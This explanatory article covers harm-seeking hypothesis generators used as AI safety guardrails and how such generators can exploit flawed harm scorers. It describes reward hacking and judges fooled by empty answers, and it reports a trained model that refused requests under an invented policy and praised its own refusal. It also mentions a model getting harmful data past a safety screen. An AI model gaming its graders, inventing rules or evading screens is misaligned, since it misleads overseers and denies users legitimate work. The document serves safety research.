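# Adversarial hypothesis generators that exploit the harm scorer or ignore plausibility

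## What a harm-seeking hypothesis generator does

A harm-seeking hypothesis generator is a component of some proposed safety checks for AI systems. When an AI agent (a system that acts by itself, for instance by running commands on a computer) plans an action, the generator proposes explanations of the available evidence under which the action would do harm. Each explanation, called a hypothesis, describes how things might stand and predicts what the action would lead to. If the generator finds a hypothesis that is both plausible and alarming, the check blocks the action. Much of the work on this idea comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators. They want to build an AI system that explains the world without acting in it, and to use it as a guardrail that blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

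The generator is a trained model, so if its developers reward it for finding harm, it may learn to produce whatever earns the reward, including hypotheses that don't describe a real hazard. Keeping such a search reliable and useful enough to run is an open problem.

### Why look for harmful explanations

Developers already test AI systems before release. Bengio calls these tests spot checks in his 2024 summary, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. They can reveal a danger, but a clean result proves little, because real use may differ from the test and because a system might recognise the test and behave well during it. He therefore wants a check that runs every time an agent proposes an action.

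That check needs an estimate of the harm the action would do, but the evidence usually fits several explanations, and the action may be harmless under most of them and disastrous under one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model in ordinary training does just as well on its objective if it settles on one explanation and drops the rest.

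*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a committee. Each member holds a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one of them is true, but nobody knows which. The committee could average its members' harm probabilities with equal weights, which works if the majority agrees with the member who is right. Suppose, though, that nine out of ten members put the chance of harm at 0.001 and the tenth puts it at 0.9. The average is about 0.09, so if the tenth member holds the true theory, the committee has understated the danger about tenfold. The committee can avoid this by using the highest estimate, because the true probability of harm is one of the members' estimates and so can't be higher than that.

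A rule that blocks an action whenever any theory predicts disaster would block every action, because some conceivable theory always predicts one. The 2024 paper therefore accounts for how plausible each theory is instead of treating all theories as equally credible. It derives formal bounds on harm from the credible theory that predicts the highest risk.

Credibility has an exact meaning here, which comes from Bayesian statistics. The prior, P(h), is the probability of a hypothesis h before anyone looks at the evidence D. The likelihood, P(D | h), is the probability of seeing that evidence if h is true. The posterior combines them:

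P(h | D) = P(h) × P(D | h) / Σ P(h′) × P(D | h′)

The sum runs over all the hypotheses and makes the posteriors add up to 1. From here on, plausibility means this posterior. Bengio's group usually ties the prior to simplicity. A hypothesis that takes L bits to write down gets a prior proportional to 2 to the power of −L, so ten extra bits cut the prior by a factor of 1,024. Each added assumption lowers the prior, and only a better fit to the evidence can offset that reduction.

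### The search

In February 2024 Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, proposed turning this into a search. His argument is short. The correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones. If it predicts that an action will cause major harm, then at least one plausible hypothesis predicts major harm. So if no plausible hypothesis does, the action is safe. The check looks for a hypothesis h such that

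P(h, harm | a, c, D) > threshold

where a is the action and c the context. The left side is the probability that h is true *and* that harm follows. It equals the plausibility of h multiplied by the harm probability that h assigns to the action (assuming that the mere proposal of an action is no evidence for or against h). This product is the joint score.

Bengio compares the search to the worst-case thoughts that sometimes make people hesitate before they act, when they think of a possibility that is consistent with everything they know and would end in catastrophe. Ideally, a program would prove that no hypothesis exceeds the threshold. Failing that, he wants search heuristics so good that finding no such hypothesis "inspires confidence that none exist". An empty search is evidence of safety only if the generator would have found a dangerous hypothesis had there been one.

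### One action, five hypotheses

Take an AI agent that looks after a company's servers. Disk space is short, and the agent proposes to delete a folder called old_backups. The evidence consists of the folder's name, a log in which no program has opened the folder for eleven months, and the presence of a newer backup system. Harm means that the company permanently loses data it needs. Here are five hypotheses, with invented numbers:

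| Hypothesis | Posterior | Harm probability | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: The folder holds old copies that the new system has replaced. | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| H2: A few employees also keep working files there. | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.0040 |
| H3: The new system skipped some archives, and the folder holds the only copies. | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.0080 |
| H4: The year-end accounting program reads its ledgers from the folder, and no other copy exists. | 0.019 | 0.90 | 0.0171 |
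| H5: A former employee hid a script that wipes every server once the folder disappears. | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0010 |

H5 is contrived because it predicts harm only by adding assumptions (a grudge, a hidden script, a trigger) that nothing in the evidence supports. H4 also sounds a little far-fetched, but a program that runs once a year would leave exactly the log the company has.

The check runs as a loop. The evidence and the proposed deletion go in, and the generator writes out a hypothesis, say H4. An evaluator with two parts then judges it. The plausibility estimator supplies the posterior, 0.019. The harm scorer, a learned model, says how harmful the predicted outcome is. The 2024 paper gives a formula that shows where the harm scorer fits in:

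P(harm | a, h) = Σ P(s | a, h) × P(harm | s)

The hypothesis determines how likely the action is to lead to each outcome s, and the scorer determines how likely s is to count as harm. Suppose that under H4 the ledgers vanish for good with probability 0.9 and a technician recovers them with probability 0.1. If the scorer gives the first outcome 1 and the second 0, the harm probability is 0.9, and the joint score is 0.019 × 0.9 = 0.0171. The generator then proposes another hypothesis, and so on. At the end the guardrail compares the result with its threshold and lets the action through, blocks it, or refers it to a person. (The same paper mentions a language model as one possible source for the second factor in the formula, and concedes that it may be an unreliable one.)

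The five joint scores add up to 0.0308. This sum is the posterior-average harm probability, the average of the hypotheses' harm probabilities weighted by their plausibility. With a threshold of 0.02, a guardrail that uses this average blocks the deletion. A guardrail that checks whether any single hypothesis has a joint score above 0.02 allows it, because the highest score, H4's, is 0.0171. A guardrail that uses the highest harm probability among the credible hypotheses works with a risk of 0.9, provided that a posterior of 0.019 is high enough to count as credible. Since no single joint score can exceed the sum, the February 2024 search needs a lower threshold than a guardrail that uses the average. The calculations below use the average and a threshold of 0.02.

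The programme has since changed its terms and some of its components, but it still separates proposing from judging. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an Explainer that proposes statements, a Predictor that assigns them probabilities, and a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted probability of harm too much.

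### Sampling instead of maximising

The generator could be a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Emmanuel Bengio et al., 2021) introduced and tested on molecule design. The network builds an object piece by piece, like water running through pipes. All the water enters at the empty starting point, every partly built object is a junction, and every finished object is a drain that takes out an amount of water equal to its reward, a measure of how good the object is. Training adjusts the network's estimates of the flow in each pipe until as much water enters every junction as leaves it. To build an object, the network starts at the source and picks each next piece with a probability proportional to the flow in the corresponding pipe. The paper proves that the network then produces object x with probability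 R(x) / Σ R(x′), where R is the reward, so an object with twice the reward turns up twice as often. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises the reward, tends to settle on one or a few top-scoring objects. A varied batch is more useful when the reward only approximates what matters, as when a computer simulation stands in for a clinical trial, because an error about one candidate then does not spoil the whole batch.

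The same method works for explanations, at least on a small scale. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis, uses these networks to sample whole statistical models in the form of graphs. It describes the networks as amortised samplers, which means that the computation for the search is done during training and each later sample takes little compute.

If a GFlowNet proposes hypotheses about the folder and its reward is the joint score, it produces H4 in 56 per cent of its samples (0.0171 / 0.0308), H3 in 26 per cent, H2 in 13, H5 in 3 and H1 in 2. These are also the probabilities of the hypotheses given that harm occurs, P(h | harm, a, c, D), the distribution that Bengio's February post proposes to sample from. Raising the reward to a power makes the network more selective. Squaring the joint score, for example, raises the share of H4 to 78 per cent. If the developers instead leave out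 plausibility and reward only the harm probability, the network works in the same way but produces H5 most often, at 49 per cent, followed by H4 at 45.

### Missed and spurious hypotheses

Bengio distinguishes two serious ways in which a learned search can get the set of hypotheses wrong. A *missed* hypothesis has a high posterior in truth, but the model gives it almost none and so never proposes it. A *spurious* hypothesis has a low posterior in truth, and the model treats it as plausible. (He also mentions small numerical errors about the right hypotheses, which further training can reduce.)

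He considers missed hypotheses the real danger. If the generator never comes up with H4, the probability is split among the other four hypotheses, and the average falls from 0.031 to 0.014. That is below the threshold, so the agent deletes the ledgers. Drawing more samples from the same model does not help, because a hypothesis with a near-zero estimated probability will not appear among them. Bengio and colleagues (2025) compare the task to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, when you can only guess where a mountain is until you have stood on it. As a partial remedy, they suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have written down, so that it misses only what people have also missed.

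Bengio worries much less about spurious hypotheses, because they make the guardrail too cautious but leave the correct hypothesis in the set. That seems right if spurious hypotheses are accidents, but it is less reassuring when training rewards the generator for finding harm, because the generator then learns to produce the spurious hypotheses that matter. Suppose somebody has ruled out H4, so that the correct average is 0.014 and the deletion may go ahead. If the plausibility estimator wrongly gives 0.05 to a persuasively written version of H5, the average rises to about 0.062, and the guardrail still blocks a harmless action. A generator that can do this for one action can probably do it for most. People soon switch off a guardrail like that, or raise the threshold until it stops bothering them, and then real hazards pass as well. Overcaution is first on the 2024 paper's list of open problems.

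This is an instance of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target. The 2025 paper illustrates it with the apocryphal story of a nail factory that met a quota for the number of nails by making many tiny, useless ones. When the quota changed to weight, the factory made huge, useless ones. In general, there is a goal A that is hard to write down and a measurable substitute B. Pushing up B improves A at first, but with enough pressure A gets worse while B keeps rising. Here, A is the discovery of real hazards and B is the evaluator's score. When a trained model does the same thing, getting a high reward in a way its developers did not intend, it is called reward hacking.

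### Honest and useful output, and three ways to lose it

An output of the search is honest if its stated plausibility and harm are both right, even if the hypothesis is false. H5, for example, is honest with a stated posterior of 0.001 but not with one of 0.05.

An honest output can still be worthless. H1, even with its correct numbers, only repeats what the company already assumed. An informative output changes a decision or names a check worth making, and H4 does both. The guardrail would allow the deletion without H4, and somebody can check H4 by opening the accounting program's settings to see where the program reads its ledgers. If it reads them elsewhere, H4 is ruled out, the average falls to 0.014 and the deletion can go ahead. If it reads them from the folder, the risk is about 0.9 and the question is settled. Ruling out H5 would mean searching every server for a hidden script, which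 would take far more work and lower the average only from 0.0308 to 0.0298.

Training a generator to seek harm can spoil its output in three ways. One is scorer exploitation, in which the generator raises the harm score by exploiting the scorer's errors rather than by finding a real hazard. Suppose H1 is plausible but nearly harmless, and the harm scorer overreacts to the phrase "gone for good". If the generator describes the outcome of H1 in those words and the scorer returns 0.5 instead of 0.001, the joint score of H1 rises from 0.0007 to 0.35, twenty times that of H4.

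The generator can also ignore plausibility. The harm score may then be correct, since H5 would be a disaster if it were true. The fault lies in a reward that doesn't account for how likely the story is, or in a plausibility estimator that a good story can sway. The remaining failure, unstable joint training, arises when the evaluator learns from the generator's output while the generator learns from the evaluator's scores. The evaluator learns to mark down stories of sabotage, the generator switches to another kind of story, and the evaluator may end up marking down alarming hypotheses in general, including H4. One response is to accept that the generator will sometimes mislead and leave the verdict to an estimator with no stake in it. *The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues from Bengio's organisation LawZero, proposes this approach and describes the work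 as under way.

### How much of the evidence is direct

There is little direct evidence, chiefly theory published by Bengio's group and an experiment in the 2024 paper. The experiment used a toy gambling game simple enough for a computer to calculate every posterior exactly. This meant nobody had to train a generator, so there was none that could misbehave. The experiment provides evidence about how cautious different guardrails are, but not about any of the three failures.

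Most of what follows about the failures themselves therefore rests on analogy. The closest parallel is automated red-teaming, in which one language model learns to write prompts that provoke another into harmful answers, and a classifier scores the answers. In both cases a generator earns its reward from a learned harm score, and the 2025 paper plans to reuse GFlowNet methods from red-teaming to sample explanations. But a red-teamer can send the prompt and read the answer, whereas nobody can run H4 to see whether it is true. Financial stress tests and failure search in aviation are closer in this respect, because analysts look for scenarios that are both bad and likely enough to take seriously, though they usually have far better-defined probabilities than anyone has for a story written in English.

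A harm score can easily leave out plausibility even when it is meant to include it. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes a search for accidents caused by computer-use agents, which operate a computer much as a person would. Its scoring guide combines three criteria into a single "harm plausibility" score from 0 to 100: whether the harmful behaviour is a credible result of an ambiguous instruction, whether the causal chain makes sense, and whether the harm is specific. But the guide describes scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 only in terms of severity, from no harm to irreversible damage. A judge who followed those descriptions would give H4 and H5 the same score of 100, although H4 is nineteen times as plausible.

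## How the generator exploits errors in the harm scorer

Suppose a generator proposes 100,050 hypotheses, and the planned action would do serious harm under 50 of them but not under the other 100,000. The harm scorer is good, giving high scores to 90 per cent of the harmful hypotheses and only 1 per cent of the harmless ones. That makes 45 correct high scores and 1,000 false ones, so only 4.3 per cent of the 1,045 high scores are correct.

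Nobody has tried to fool the scorer yet, and the result is this poor only because harmful hypotheses are rare. For even half of the alarms to be correct, the scorer's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to 0.045 per cent. If the developers now reward the generator for high scores, about 22 in every 23 rewards will go to hypotheses that the scorer wrongly flagged as harmful. Training makes rewarded outputs more likely, so the generator will mostly learn to produce more of these false alarms.

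### Why harder searching finds more error

A harm score is the true harm plus an error:

score = true harm + error

A search for high scores acts on the sum, so it picks hypotheses that are harmful, hypotheses that the scorer overrates, and especially hypotheses that are a bit of both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the proportions for the simplest case, in which true value and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). If both average zero, then

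expected true harm = score × Var(true harm) / (Var(true harm) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity spreads. If the two spread equally, half of any high score is error. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, the best of 100 hypotheses scores about 3.5 on average, of which 1.8 is error. The best of 10,000 scores about 5.4, of which 2.7 is error. The longer search did find a more harmful hypothesis, but it also overstated the harm by more.

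This case is favourable because true harm still rises with the score. It is less favourable when real hazards are rare, because true harm then hardly varies between hypotheses while the scorer's errors vary as much as ever. The fraction in the formula therefore falls towards zero.

### When a few errors are enormous

How much the generator can exploit the harm scorer depends largely on how common very large scoring errors are. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error's size grows. Wealth is heavy-tailed, whereas height is light-tailed (nobody is ten times as tall as average).

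If true harm and the scorer's error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a hypothesis with a score of 10 most likely has 5 of harm and 5 of error. If the error instead has a heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a single very large error is far more likely than two fairly large values at once, and the expected true harm drops to about 0.4. At a score of 100, it is about 0.04. Past a certain point, a higher score is evidence of less harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more generally that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting ever higher scores ends up no better than selecting at random.

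Developers usually try to contain such errors with a KL penalty, which charges the generator for moving away from a reference model, a fixed language model that is often the generator as it was before this training. The charge is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

where P(x) is the probability that the generator writes text x and Q(x) is the probability under the reference model. The generator then maximises its average score minus a constant times the divergence. The hope is that the scorer is reliable about ordinary text and that the penalty keeps the generator there.

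When the scorer's error has a heavy tail, the divergence penalty can be too small to prevent exploitation. Suppose the reference model writes some text that scores 1,000 with a probability of one in a billion. A generator that writes it 1 per cent of the time gains 10 points of average score, and the divergence is only 0.15 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Larger errors can give the same gain with less divergence. If a text that scores a million has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, the generator can gain 10 points by writing it once in 100,000 outputs, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, the two probabilities might instead be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases. Kwa and colleagues prove that under heavy-tailed error some policies earn an arbitrarily high score with almost no divergence while being no more useful than the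 reference model.

They point out that a bounded reward prevents this extreme failure, and a harm score that is a probability can't exceed 1. This is a real but limited advantage of the guardrail design, because accurate scores for routine actions are around 0.001, so a false 0.5 can do a lot of damage while staying well below the cap. The cap also gives a lost folder and a lost power grid the same score if both are certain. Developers who fix that by scoring the number of people hurt or the money lost make the score unbounded again.

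Kwa and colleagues tested whether two reward models, which are trained to predict how much people would like a text, produce heavy-tailed scores. The scores looked roughly normal for the most part, and a search for high-scoring token sequences found only small gains, which required enormous divergence from the reference model. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to search for nonsense that a top-ranked reward model would score highly. Careful reference answers averaged 17.5 points, and the two versions of the search reached 33.6 and 43.8. This suggests that the earlier search may have been too weak to find the worst errors, although the two studies tested different reward models, and the existence of high-scoring nonsense doesn't show how probable it is under a reference model.

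Light-tailed errors are not enough either, because the reassuring theorem also requires the errors to be independent of the true value. If a scorer is exactly right about extreme hypotheses but noisy about ordinary ones, the highest scores go to ordinary hypotheses that it happens to overrate, however high the developers set the threshold. Kwa and colleagues give such an example, and they think real reward models probably violate independence.

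### Where a generator finds the errors

Some errors occur on text unlike anything in the scorer's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. It may learn that longer is better without limit, and a model optimised against it will then write very long answers. A harm scorer trained on incident reports could similarly have learned that long chains of consequences go with bad outcomes, and give a top score to a forty-step chain unlike any in the reports. High-scoring text needn't be readable, as the gibberish shows, but the generator has to search for it, because being strange isn't enough to earn a high score. Zhang and colleagues also tried random tokens, which averaged −3.4.

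Other errors involve normal text. Descriptions of disasters often contain words such as "irreversible" and "gone for good", so these words are fairly good evidence of harm in text that nobody has optimised. But adding them to a description doesn't make the described outcome more harmful. In the server example from the previous section, those words raised the joint score of the harmless hypothesis H1 to 0.35. A generative flow network would now produce H1 in 92 per cent of its samples, because sampling for variety helps little when one erroneous score outweighs every accurate score.

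Chance also causes scoring errors. Suppose the evaluator saves time by sampling and scoring only one outcome of each hypothesis. H2, under which a few employees keep working files in the folder, has a true harm probability of 0.02, so one evaluation in fifty returns a score of 1. If the generator proposes a hundred hypotheses like H2, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 87 per cent. A guardrail that keeps the highest score will therefore usually keep a fluke. This is the easiest error to remove, because the developers can score the winner again with fresh samples, although rescoring does not remove errors tied to the wording. A generator that trains on average reward also gains little from chance errors, because good and bad luck cancel out over many attempts.

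### Reading a hypothesis or calculating from it

A scorer that reads the whole hypothesis can react to anything in it, including tone. One way to make wording matter less is to have the scorer judge only the outcomes, and then calculate the probability of harm with the formula from the previous section, P(harm | a, h) = Σ P(s | a, h) × P(harm | s).

Under H1, the new backup system has replaced the old copies. The calculation might give a probability of 0.999 that the company loses nothing it needs and 0.001 that it loses something it needs. If those outcomes are scored 0 and 1, the harm probability is 0.001, however ominously the generator describes the deletion. The phrase "gone for good" can distort the score only if it appears in an outcome's description, and developers can restrict those descriptions to a fixed form, such as a list of files that notes whether each has another copy.

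Some indirect evidence supports giving a scorer less to read. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models checking an answer against a reference solution were much harder to fool when the prompt left out the original question.

The calculation requires a value for P(s | a, h), and if the generator supplies those probabilities itself, it can write a hypothesis under which disaster is certain. The harm probability is then correct, as it was for H5 and its hidden script, so catching the problem depends entirely on the plausibility estimator. The calculation also relies on the scorer's definition of harm, which may be wrong.

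### Harm that happens and harm that somebody records

A scorer learns about harm from records such as incident reports, complaints, and error logs. In their 2024 paper on guardrails, Bengio and colleagues ask what happens if the system learns to predict the record instead of the harm. They compare two theories that differ only in what the harm label means. In one, the label is 1 when harm has occurred, and in the other, it is 1 when harm is *recorded* as having occurred.

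As long as the recording works, both theories assign the same probability to every observation, so each Bayesian update leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If they start out equally credible, they are still equally credible after a million correct records. If the recording ever fails, the new data come from the faulty record, so the evidence starts to favour the wrong theory, perhaps strongly.

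In the paper, the danger comes from an agent that tampers with the record so that harm goes unnoticed. A harm-seeking generator is instead rewarded for predicting a record that shows harm, even if no harm occurs. Suppose the company's scorer was trained on automatic data-loss alerts. The generator could propose that deleting old_backups will set off such an alert because the monitoring program still lists the folder. This hypothesis may well be plausible, and it predicts what the scorer was trained to count as harm, even though nobody would lose any data.

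Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer. If the guardrail considers every sufficiently credible theory and acts on the most alarming one, it will probably keep considering both of these theories for as long as the recording works. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. This protects against missing harm but doesn't prevent false alarms, since the most alarming theory is the one in which the alert is accurate.

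### Over-optimisation curves

The best-known measurements of what happens when a model is optimised against a flawed scorer come from Gao and colleagues in 2022. Because human judgements are expensive, they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons to serve as imperfect substitutes. They optimised a language model against a substitute, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n (writing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score), and tracked the scores from both the substitute and the original reward model.

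The substitute's score kept rising. The true score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fit the true score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly exploitation reduces them. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, leaving no net gain from the optimisation. The researchers fitted it to searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000. Larger substitutes had a smaller β. Substitutes trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

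Independent normal errors can make the true score lower than the substitute predicts, but they can't explain why it falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers that have moved outside the range where the substitute was reliable. They also found that a KL penalty didn't improve the true score available at a given divergence. It had about the same effect as stopping earlier, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

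A harm-seeking generator presumably has such a peak too, but its developers can't locate it from the harm score, because the score keeps rising past it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a stronger theoretical claim about AI systems that pursue a fixed, flawed objective. Under the conditions they set out, very capable pursuit leads to catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting capability by the right amount gives good results, though the right amount is hard to know.

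*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a curve of the same shape in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate scorer. Correcting for answer length, an obvious thing to exploit, did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

The most useful update for a developer concerns the amount of labelled data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

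√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K the permitted divergence. Going from 600 labels to 300,000 increases √log M by only about 40 per cent. The formula also gives a rule for how hard to search: K should grow in step with log M. Best-of-n uses up roughly log n of divergence, so the number of candidates worth searching grows about in proportion to the number of labels. Labels for real catastrophes are scarce, which is a reason to keep a harm search shorter than the available computing power would allow.

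### Judges that accept an empty answer

A language model prompted to act as a judge is an obvious choice of harm scorer. Such judges often agree with people on ordinary material, but they also make errors that no person would make. Zhao and colleagues discovered such errors when a training run collapsed. The model in training had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", which the judge kept marking correct. They then tried ten empty or formulaic responses on a range of judges. GPT-4o accepted a lone colon as a correct answer in up to 35 per cent of cases, and two large open models accepted "Thought process:" in roughly 60 to 90 per cent. On one set of questions, however, GPT-o1 and Claude 4 accepted the ten responses less than 1 per cent of the time on average.

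Those models are old now, and newer judges can be more robust. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested seven judges on fourteen such patterns, and one released in 2026 accepted essentially one of them. Their main question was which flaw a model in training will exploit first. Their answer is a product they call exposure:

exposure = how often the model writes the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

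In one study, researchers trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a judge as the only source of reward. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it started with the pattern that had the highest exposure, which is the judge's error rate on a pattern multiplied by how often the model produces it. The error rate alone predicted the first pattern in only 6. So if the phrase "gone for good" causes a harm scorer to err 30 per cent of the time and appears in 2 per cent of the generator's hypotheses, it has over 600 times the exposure of a strange string that causes errors 95 per cent of the time but appears once in 100,000 hypotheses. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more readily later replaced the first one.

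The researchers had planted these patterns in the model's earlier training because the model almost never produced them on its own (19 times in about 175,000 responses). When they didn't plant the patterns, they saw no exploitation within 300 training steps. A real generator might therefore take much longer to find flaws in the harm scorer, or find different ones.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Most answers to an easy problem are correct, so a successful trick scores little above average, but on a hard problem it may be the only answer that scores at all. This is a concern for harm-seeking generators because most planned actions are harmless. Finding a harmful hypothesis about a harmless action is an extremely hard problem, since no honest answer deserves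 a high score and only a trick can get one.

Better judges may still be exploited. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that give a score at once with judges that reason first, using a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of truth. Every model trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up exploiting it. Larger judges delayed this, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. The largest non-reasoning judge had agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b in an ordinary test, but that result was a poor guide to how the judge would hold up when a model was trained against it.

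Models trained against the reasoning judges also got high marks from gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that one model had learned to refuse the request, invent a policy that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. A hypothesis generator could similarly add false support to its story by inventing a safety standard that the action violates and claiming that experts have confirmed the danger.

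### Learning what the grader wants

Besides the particular tricks described so far, reinforcement learning may teach the generator a general tendency to work out what the grader rewards and supply it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward one coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. They then measured how much more often a model used a style when it believed that graders liked it.

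The method avoids the problem that a model may distrust a statement about its grader when it appears in a prompt. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what graders prefer.

Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The difference stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other. The pattern extended to honesty, since whether the late version kept a promise to its supervisor depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on its rewards. That version favoured the grader by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the normal model.

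Nobody has run this test on a hypothesis generator. If one did acquire the tendency, fixing individual flaws in the scorer would help less, because the generator would adapt to whatever it believed about the revised scorer. Even without such beliefs, a generator may be able to exploit the scorer by trying repeatedly. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) found that a model instructed to get harmful training data past a safety screen succeeded once it had enough attempts.

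### What ensembles, penalties and held-back scorers can do

Adding a second harm scorer is an obvious defence, but it helps much less if the two scorers share a weakness. In the example of 100,050 hypotheses, suppose the second scorer has the same error rates as the first, and an alarm counts only if both agree. If their mistakes are independent, the false alarms drop from 1,000 to 10. Both scorers still flag about 40 of the 50 harmful hypotheses, so 80 per cent of the alarms are correct. But if half of each scorer's false alarms come from a shared weakness, perhaps because both were trained on the same incident reports, both scorers wrongly flag about 500 harmless hypotheses, and only 7 per cent of the alarms are correct. A generator trained against both scorers will concentrate on those 500 hypotheses.

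Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), whom Aouad and colleagues cite, concluded that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Asking one judge several times and taking the majority vote is weaker still. Zhao and colleagues found that it does not reliably stop empty answers and can make matters worse, as one would expect if the judge makes the same mistake each time.

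With an uncertainty penalty, the developers average the scores from several scorers and subtract something when the scores differ widely, on the theory that scores vary more where the scorers are unreliable. The penalty can't catch an error that all the scorers share. It also lowers the scores of unusual but real hazards. For example, if three scorers give H4, the yearly accounting program, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the penalty lowers the score of the hypothesis the company most needs to hear about.

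According to Aouad and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues (2023) show that training on a plain estimate of the reward can fail where training on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant cases well enough. That condition is least likely to hold for rare disasters. In Aouad and colleagues' own simplified model, the limit of √log M applies to any method that uses the M comparisons, so an ensemble or a penalty built from the same labels can make better use of them but can't get around the limit.

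Developers can also repair known flaws. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 empty openings, marked as wrong, to a judge's training data, and the judge then rejected almost all of the empty answers in their tests, including ones it had not seen. Retraining a scorer on the generator's own output causes further problems, discussed later. Blocking a single pattern is less effective. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one in four runs, the models exploited another pattern instead. Exposure had predicted the new pattern in three of the four runs, so a developer can at least list the likely successors before training begins.

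A held-back scorer, which checks the results but takes no part in training, works well against flaws peculiar to the training scorer. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, gpt-oss-120b served as the held-back scorer and exposed every model that had learned to exploit a judge that didn't reason. It failed to expose the models trained with reasoning judges, and those judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning. The trick still worked after the researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn about it.

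That family resemblance may not fully explain the result, because the trick also worked on a judge that had not supplied the reasoning, GPT-4.1, although it comes from the same developer, OpenAI. On a public creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the outputs of one such model, with 8 billion parameters, to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time. The benchmark used different prompts and compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. The other two small models did not do as well on it, so the trick does not always transfer. The failure came to light only because people read the outputs. A developer who had looked only at the two held-back judges would have concluded that training had gone very well.

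## Why contrived stories can win even when the harm score is correct

Suppose the harm scorer no longer makes mistakes. It gives a 1 to a hypothesis that makes disaster certain and 0.001 to one that makes harm a one-in-a-thousand accident. Loaded phrases and invented safety standards no longer raise the score. But the generator can still write a hypothesis under which the action really would end in disaster, and a perfect scorer has to give that hypothesis a 1. Only the evaluator's plausibility judgment can stop it from winning.

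### A disaster that begins with this action

The simplest hypothesis of this sort is a delayed-disaster hypothesis, which copies the ordinary theory until the agent acts and then adds a catastrophe. In the server example, it might be that the servers work exactly as everyone thinks, but once somebody deletes old_backups, every disk in the building goes blank. The generator can write one for any action, without knowing anything about servers.

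The evidence can't count against it. Nobody has deleted the folder yet, so both theories assign the same probability to every log entry so far. The likelihoods cancel, which leaves

P(delayed disaster | D) / P(ordinary | D) = P(delayed disaster) / P(ordinary)

Another ten years of logs would not change this ratio, so everything rests on the prior.

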